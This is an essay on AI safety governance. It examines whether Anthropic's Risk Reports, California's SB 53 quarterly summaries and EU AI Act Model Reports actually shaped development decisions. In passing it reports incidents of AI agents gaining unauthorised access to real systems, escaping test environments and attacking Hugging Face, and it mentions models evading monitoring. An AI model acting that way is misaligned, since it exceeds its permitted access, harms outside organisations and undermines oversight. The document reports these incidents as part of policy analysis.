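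The higher risk rating may not be why Anthropic decided against releasing Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other plausible reasons. Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks, considered it too dangerous to sell, or worried that a release would help competitors move faster. Anthropic also kept using Model 2 heavily inside the company, where a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successors. If the rating had driven the decision, one would expect some limit on that use.

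The higher rating didn't stop the next release either. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated the August rating and said it was releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. That is consistent with the policy, which requires no specific step when the rating rises from "very low" to "low".

The evidence behind the new rating came from outside the reporting schedule. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It found them in a large review of old test records, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, set out its response to those incidents and to another that the UK AI Security Institute had reported.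 Anthropic had rated the danger in its August Risk Report, but a letter from members of Congress, sent by the Office of Rep. Casar, asked whether it would hold back training runs or deployments until METR had finished an independent review of the incidents.

METR's two reviews of the August report were also slow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) took 67 days. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

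METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the coverage date. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic had said that it had not reached the threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before.

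By the time METR raised this doubt, Anthropic had finished training two more models. It completed Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even a highly critical review in November would have come too late to affect the decision to train them.

Anthropic had also redefined the threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Under the new wording, AI progress at a steady overall rate would not cross the threshold, even if that rate was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might continue at the same rate. The distinction is sensible, but a company that can redefine its warning threshold five weeks before reporting against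 it has a good deal of control over whether it reports a crossing. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act with caution if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it.

One formal consequence does depend on this threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it and publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report, the policy requires a full external review. Outsiders who think the company has already crossed the threshold can't invoke the rule, because it applies only when Anthropic itself reaches that conclusion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued in November, based on METR's findings, that the company had already crossed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

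Outsiders have trouble checking the answer because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to keep confidential information from helping other developers speed up. McCandlish defended the redactions on the same grounds and promised a separate company report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy and what new precautions it was taking. The promise was a response to METR's study, not to the Risk Report schedule, which allowed Anthropic to wait until mid-February 2027.

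More frequent reporting wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because even a monthly report would be late if it relied on lagging indicators. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of 26 October that it measures its pace of development with such indicators and might not recognise a major acceleration until after it had happened.

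### Decisions made outside the schedule

Anthropic's most important safety decisions of 2025 and 2026 followed new models and incidents, not reporting dates. The first came in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters for questions about weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed these safeguards, though it hadn't established that it did.

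Anthropic had prepared for this for at least seven months. In October 2024 it described the filters, access controls and monitoring that its teams were already building. The old policy gave it a strong reason to build these safeguards, because without them it would have had to hold back a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic regards this pressure as one of the policy's successes. The preparation is the clearest sign of anticipation in the company's record, but the teams were anticipating a blocked release, and a reporting deadline wouldn't have put them under the same pressure.

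Even here, Anthropic made the standard easier to meet earlier in the same month that it first applied. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question depended more on many people having unguarded access to a model, or on a model acting on its own inside the company, than on an employee stealing it.

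The second case is Mythos Preview. Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Until then, it gave access to a limited group of partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months because of the delay. He has an interest in making this estimate, but the sequence of releases supports his basic account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. In June the company released the next model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards and Mythos 5 for restricted use without them, according to their joint system card (Anthropic, 2026).

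The Risk Report schedule had little to do with Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The February report appeared while the decision was open, but its assessment of automated research covered models only up to Opus 4.6. More importantly, Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking abilities, and Mowshowitz points out that even the August report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. Anthropic did publish a separate risk analysis of Mythos Preview, but this was prompted by the model rather than the reporting schedule. In it, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released but rated its risk as higher than that of earlier models, though still very low. The public learned the details of the model in April, at least five weeks after Anthropic first had a model of this kind.

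Anthropic's position on slowing down also changed between reports. On 14 August, the company was not slowing development broadly. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next Risk Report was still at least two months away.

Anthropic then delayed the next model's pretraining. In the October filing, it said it needed better protection against theft of the model and the company's intellectual property, and warned that it might delay any stage of development again if it lacked confidence in its security. No Risk Report was due, and no clause in the policy required the delay. Anthropic made the change before the run began, when changing a plan costs least, although its computing contracts ran on a separate schedule. Investors learned of the decision from the filing, more than three months before the deadline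 for the next Risk Report.

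## California's quarterly risk summaries

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because no law required it. California law, by contrast, requires the largest AI developers to send the state every three months a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

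### Who reports what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers don't have to tell the state when they begin such a training run. The heavier duties, including the quarterly summary, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

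The reports cover catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the federal FRONTIER Act. The model must contribute to the harm by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

| Document | When | Who receives it | What the law requires next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Nothing |
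| Transparency report | By the release of a new model | The public | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | The office must review it |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | Nothing |
| Safety framework | Reviewed yearly | The public | The company must follow it |

A company that fails to file, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

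### From assessment to reader

Suppose a company finishes assessing a new model on 10 January, judges the risk acceptable and gives the model to its engineers the next day. If its next summary is due on 31 March, the Office of Emergency Services learns of the assessment 80 days after it was finished, when the engineers have already been using the model for most of a quarter.

The law somewhat constrains the company's decision in January. The company's published framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If the company promises in the framework to add monitoring above a certain level of risk, it must do so or risk a penalty. But the company chooses what to promise and can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The framework doesn't have to cover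 decisions to start a training run or buy computing power.

The law also leaves the timing of the assessment to the company. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that rarely assesses its models will have little to summarise. The company can also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or require the office to agree. Anthropic, which publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, could argue that the same schedule is reasonable for its summaries to the state.

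The law doesn't require any executive or director to read or sign the summary. However, large developers must give certain employees a way to raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns and the company's responses at least once a quarter with officers and directors, who can stop a training run.

The law requires no action on a quarterly summary after it arrives. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, may forward them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and must publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027, but these provisions don't cover the summaries. An official who finds a summary alarming can question the company, but the law doesn't oblige the company to answer and gives the official no power to halt anything. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI identified this gap in *Why SB 53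 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argued that a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe needs the legal authority to respond.

The penalties apply to bad reporting and broken promises, not to high risk, so a company that truthfully reports a serious danger and carries on has met its filing duty. Even the maximum penalty equals only half a day's spending on the $200 million, 100-day training run in the earlier example.

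The quarterly summary has one advantage over the public transparency report because it was designed to cover models that stay inside the company, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. For a model that is later released, the summary has this advantage only if a filing falls due before the release. If staff use a model for six weeks before release, that happens a little less than half the time.

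### How the summaries became confidential

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first tried a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers, before training a model, to have safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it for a first offence, and 30% for repeat offences. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed from their report.

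SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of internally used models; companies would instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The new text had appeared only late the week before, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

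The final law exempts the summaries from California's public records act and directs the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety. This is a serious concern, since a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help an attacker. A company may also write more frankly for a small readership. But the law already lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from their public frameworks and transparency reports if they describe what they removed and why. The legislature could have applied that rule to the summaries too.

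Confidentiality removes most of the outside pressure that could make a late report matter. Customers can't leave over a report they can't see, investors can't ask about it and independent researchers can't check its reasoning. Only the Office of Emergency Services can see it, and the office has no duty to read it. The change was particularly harmful because, according to the committee's own analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

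### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, the act also requires more detailed safety frameworks but otherwise closely resembles SB 53.

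Illinois combines the 72-hour limit with a different kind of scheduled report. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, and most of it takes effect in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists a yearly audit by an independent outsider among the main duties, the first such requirement in any state, but no quarterly risk summary. The full audit and any incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and the company publishes a redacted summary of the audit.

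The Illinois audit is likely to influence a company more than California's summary does, even though it is annual rather than quarterly. The company doesn't write the audit, the official who can sue receives it directly, and outsiders can see part of it. But the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audit will also be of little use for a decision about a particular model, because AI time horizons would grow about sevenfold between audits at METR's January pace.

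### The first year

Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers from about that time, noted that the Office of Emergency Services hadn't yet released its official reporting system and was taking reports through contact details on its website.

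Cal OES now runs a secure portal for both incident reports and periodic summaries. A company on the default schedule would have filed about three summaries by early December, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the portal, doesn't give the number received. Cal OES has also hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote a long study of how to put the law into practice.

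The clearest alleged breach involves public documents. In September, Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework under which it would rate every new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the documents released with GPT-5.6 or with GPT-6 Astra, which came out a week before Capital's article.

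OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had evaluated both models under an older internal framework, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework contains no separate assessment of loss of control.

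The ratings may be missing because OpenAI assessed the risk but didn't publish the result. But the Midas Project could make its case only because the framework and the release documents were public. Only the state government and the company could check a quarterly summary in the same way. Even with those documents public, the criticism of Astra came after OpenAI had launched it.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and it seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices generally, so a breach of SB 53 could support the unfair competition claim, but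 $2,500 is far below SB 53's maximum penalty.

Attorney General Bonta obtained important information by investigating OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta had also subpoenaed the company in the autumn. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because, it says, OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

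The quarterly summaries don't go to Attorney General Bonta's office. The office that receives them must limit who sees them, and they cover catastrophic risk rather than every loss of control. OpenAI could therefore have filed accurate summaries on time and Bonta would still have had most of these questions.

No one has publicly traced a change in a training run, a budget or a release to one of the summaries. This is weaker evidence against influence than the similar finding about Anthropic's Risk Reports, because anyone can compare a published Risk Report with what Anthropic did next. Outsiders don't know what a company reported in its California summaries, or when, so they wouldn't recognise a response to them. If a company tightened its monitoring in March because a summary was due at the end of the month, the public record wouldn't show it.

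The summaries are unlikely to have had a large effect, because the law doesn't require anyone to respond to them. If a developer had cancelled a release after a conversation with the state, an employee, customer or investor would probably have talked about it by now. Small effects are plausible, but outsiders can't currently measure them. The Office of Emergency Services could help without revealing secrets by publishing how many summaries it has received, how old the assessments were and how often its staff asked follow-up questions.

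### Formality or evidence

Before the first summary was due, Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* broadly welcomed SB 53 but warned that quarterly filing could become a formality, because companies must file even when nothing has changed. It argued that the summaries would be useful only if the Office of Emergency Services analysed and shared them in ways that improved regulators' understanding.

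The complaint about empty filings now looks weak, because it would have been unusual in 2026 for a leading AI company to go a quarter without changes. The concern about analysis is much stronger, because the law does not require the office to analyse or share the summaries. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project also partly supports the concern about formality. If the company wrote its new framework mainly to explain existing practice to regulators, the law led to a new document but may not have changed how OpenAI assesses its models.

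The main defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to produce evidence first and stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a dilemma for legislators. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and lets government bodies check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

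The Carnegie paper draws on inside knowledge of the law, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. One author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Another author, Chen, now works at the office that receives the filings. The paper doesn't claim that the law is sufficient, and says California must still make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

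On this view, a summary that changes nothing at the company can still be worthwhile if it leads to a better law two years later. That aim is reasonable, but it requires the information to reach legislators. SB 53 explicitly allows the office to send them incident reports but has no similar provision for the quarterly summaries.

### What prompted the November recommendations

On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for stricter rules. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

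Judging by the dates, incidents appear to have prompted these proposals, rather than evidence from scheduled filings, which would have been important support for the Carnegie defence. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The recommendations followed two months later. The governor's office linked them to dozens of recent cases in which AI models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, and to concern about self-improving AI. SB 53's first yearly report on incidents wasn't due until January.

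The summaries may still have influenced the details of the proposals. The state agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, whose staff could have drawn on their reading of the summaries. They may have explained which risks companies were already monitoring, or how little the summaries contained. But the incidents are enough to explain why the state acted when it did.

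California also did not depend on SB 53's mandatory reports to learn about the incidents. NPR reports that OpenAI disclosed some of them voluntarily and that outside researchers found others. Many probably fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not qualify. The November recommendations would expand incident reporting, which suggests the state now considers the 2025 definition too narrow.

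The proposals also bring back ideas that California had rejected or dropped. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and an early version of SB 53 included audits starting in 2030. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Mandatory testing during training would go much further, because the state would get findings while a company could still easily change a training run. The shutdown power would let officials act on those findings.

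## European reports due when a product is released

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to tell a company to withdraw an advanced AI model from the European market, which is close to the shutdown power that California's officials proposed in November. The Commission also receives a risk report on each such model around the time of its release. California's law requires a report by release too, but nobody there has to act on it.

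The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of these models. That can be early enough to influence training. Even if a company planning a run of 10^26 operations waited until it passed 10^25 to send the notice, only 10% of the computing would be done, well before the 24% freeze date in the earlier example. But the notice mainly establishes that the rules apply to the model, and the detailed risk assessment comes later.

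Most of the leading developers comply by following a Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act and may face more questions.

### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets most of the deadlines.

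| Document | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first |
| Update after the company deliberately changes a model | Before the change reaches the market |
| Regular update, for a company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
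| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and the company may redact it only where national security law requires. The company has to justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, list the conditions under which that view would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must include random samples from its tests. It also has to outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. This outline is a less detailed version of the advance notice that the US Commerce Department wanted in 2024, and its timing depends on when the current model is released.

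A company can use the 15-day allowance only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the product and anything that materially changes the wider risks. The AI Office may therefore receive the company's conclusion at release and most of the evidence three weeks later.

Only the six-monthly update is a scheduled report. A company can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The update is also required only for a company's most capable models. At the pace of releases in 2026, a developer that replaces its best model every few months will rarely have to write an update, because it will be writing a new Model Report instead.

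Companies that sign the Code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine, through the assessment behind the report, that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding, and withhold or recall it if necessary. California has no such rule. Under the Code, however, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them, much as Anthropic does under its own policy.

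The timing is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model than to the AI Office. The company must complete a full assessment before release, and Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before then. A company that follows this recommendation will have outside evaluators' findings while it can still postpone the launch. The AI Office receives the report at launch or afterwards, when it can only try to reverse the company's decision, and a recall would achieve little if the model's weights were public.

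### The Commission's powers in December 2026

Companies have had to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. It can now request information, demand access to a model for its own tests, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion a year could be fined up to €300 million, which is hundreds of times California's maximum and enough to change the calculation in the earlier example of a $200 million training run.

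Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the European Commission require safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawing a model sets only the general test that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in competition cases.

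So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

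In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings against both could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. As in California, the regulator was responding to incidents the companies had disclosed, and nothing public suggests that a Model Report alerted it.

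The Act may not cover those incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On either reading, a model that a company uses only internally can go a long time without a Model Report, because the report is due when the company places the model on the market.

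Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission hasn't yet ordered a company to withdraw a model, though it has come much closer to doing so with a social media product.

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a low-bandwidth version of its video app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of a new feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, and to send the Commission a report before launching it. TikTok launched the programme without sending the report.

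On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment within 24 hours and for other information by 26 April, according to CDE Almería's *Commission asks TikTok for more details on risk assessment*. TikTok missed the first deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings over suspected breaches of Articles 34 and 35, which cover the assessment and reduction of risks. EUbusiness reported that the new deadlines were 23 April for the assessment and 3 May for the other information.

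The Commission warned that day that TikTok could face a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, plus periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income, if it didn't reply on time (Euronews, 2024). The Commission also said it intended to suspend the rewards programme. According to Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU*, the suspension could have begun on 24 April and would have lasted 60 days, with the possibility of renewal.

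TikTok suspended the programme across the EU on 24 April, a week after the first request and two days after the threat. On 5 August the Commission accepted two commitments under Article 71 of the act: TikTok would withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and would not launch another that got around the withdrawal. Any breach would violate the act and could lead to a fine. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) says the case closed 105 days after it opened and was the first that the Commission had closed under the act. TikTok didn't concede that it had broken the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

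The duty to report hadn't stopped the launch, and a formal request hadn't produced the report on time. The Commission's power to suspend the programme is the best explanation for why TikTok then switched it off. The threat of fines probably added to the pressure, and TikTok already had another case open against it under the same act. But TikTok could have avoided a fine for not replying by sending the report, without switching off the programme. Once the Commission was ready to impose a suspension within days, TikTok had little to gain by keeping the programme running and contesting the decision.

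The reporting duty still helped, because the Commission only had to show that the company had launched a product without filing the required assessment. Proving that the rewards scheme harmed teenagers' mental health could have taken years. The Commission could therefore act within weeks of the launch, before the programme had spread beyond two countries.

Acting against a leading AI model would be harder. TikTok lost a new promotional feature but kept its main app, while an AI developer might lose its best-selling product, and businesses that had built software on the model would suffer too. The developer would therefore have more reason to fight, which, along with the wider harm, would make the Commission more hesitant to act. If a signatory released a model without a Model Report, the Commission could show the omission as easily as it did with TikTok. But because the Code is voluntary,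 it would still have to connect the omission to a duty in the AI Act itself.

### Model cards that came late

Before the European rules applied, release reports depended on companies' promises, and in 2025 several were published after the models they described. The best-documented case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released an experimental version on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as the leader on common benchmarks, but published no model card. *Google breaks its promises*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

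According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports would cover safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 2 April 2025, Google said that it had tested its latest model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming".

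Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release. An AI governance expert called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", without naming an interval. Google updated the card on 27 June, by which time the model was generally available, and published a longer report at about the same time.

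Google's defence depended on what counts as a release. It publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. This is a weak defence for a model already open to the public, since calling it "experimental" doesn't reduce what people can do with it. Google's promises, at least in the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote, also gave no deadline. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter that accused Google of a breach of trust and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

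If Google's account is right, its tests could have influenced the release, although the card came too late to do so. The delay meant that outsiders couldn't question the results before millions of people had access to the model. Public criticism after the launch doesn't seem to have changed the release. It may also have had little effect on the card's publication, because Google had promised a card a week before the Fortune article appeared.

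Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. It issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta published a card for Llama 4, but critics said it lacked detail.

Google's card appeared 16 business days after the release, so it would have missed the Code's deadline by one business day. The Code would also have required an interim report straight away. However, these rules cover reports to the AI Office. The Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could meet every European deadline and still delay publication.

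Timeliness looks better in 2026 at two of the main developers. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has the same date as the model's announcement, and OpenAI published safety documents alongside GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project complained that those OpenAI documents lacked risk ratings, not that they were late. Google is harder to judge because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows when many of its cards were last updated, which can hide the original date. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025 and does not show the April card or the three weeks when the model had no card.

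### Models delayed or withheld in Europe

If reporting duties influenced releases, some models might reach Europe late. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* looked for such delays in 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

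GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release.

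Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, although several restricted their most sensitive models to selected partners. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does, citing the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

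The clearest European case of 2026 involved competition law, and neither Apple nor the European Commission blamed a duty to report. In June Apple said that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU because the Digital Markets Act would force it to give outside AI systems almost unlimited access to its devices. The Commission replied that the decision was Apple's own, and that the company had asked to be exempted from the act's interoperability rules, which the law doesn't allow, according to Point.md's *Запуск Siri AI в странах ЕС перенесли из-за регуляторных требований*.

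GovAI's finding on the AI Act is useful, but its data cover only ten months in which the rules for general-purpose models applied, and the Commission could not enforce the rules during that time. GovAI also had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for delays they caused themselves.

Comparing American and European release dates can also miss effects that reach both markets. A company's risk assessment covers the model wherever people use it. If work on a Model Report turned up a serious flaw, the company would probably fix it or postpone the launch everywhere, and there would still be no gap between the two dates. The comparison also would not show any safeguards that developers have added after their dialogues with the AI Office, which began in 2025. Those dialogues are confidential, and no developer has publicly credited a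 Model Report with delaying or changing a model. The AI Office could check for such effects by comparing the safeguards a company planned before its assessment with those in the finished report.

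## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 and publicly explained why. On 18 August it announced that it had halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 September it began a wider pause, which stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### The August announcement

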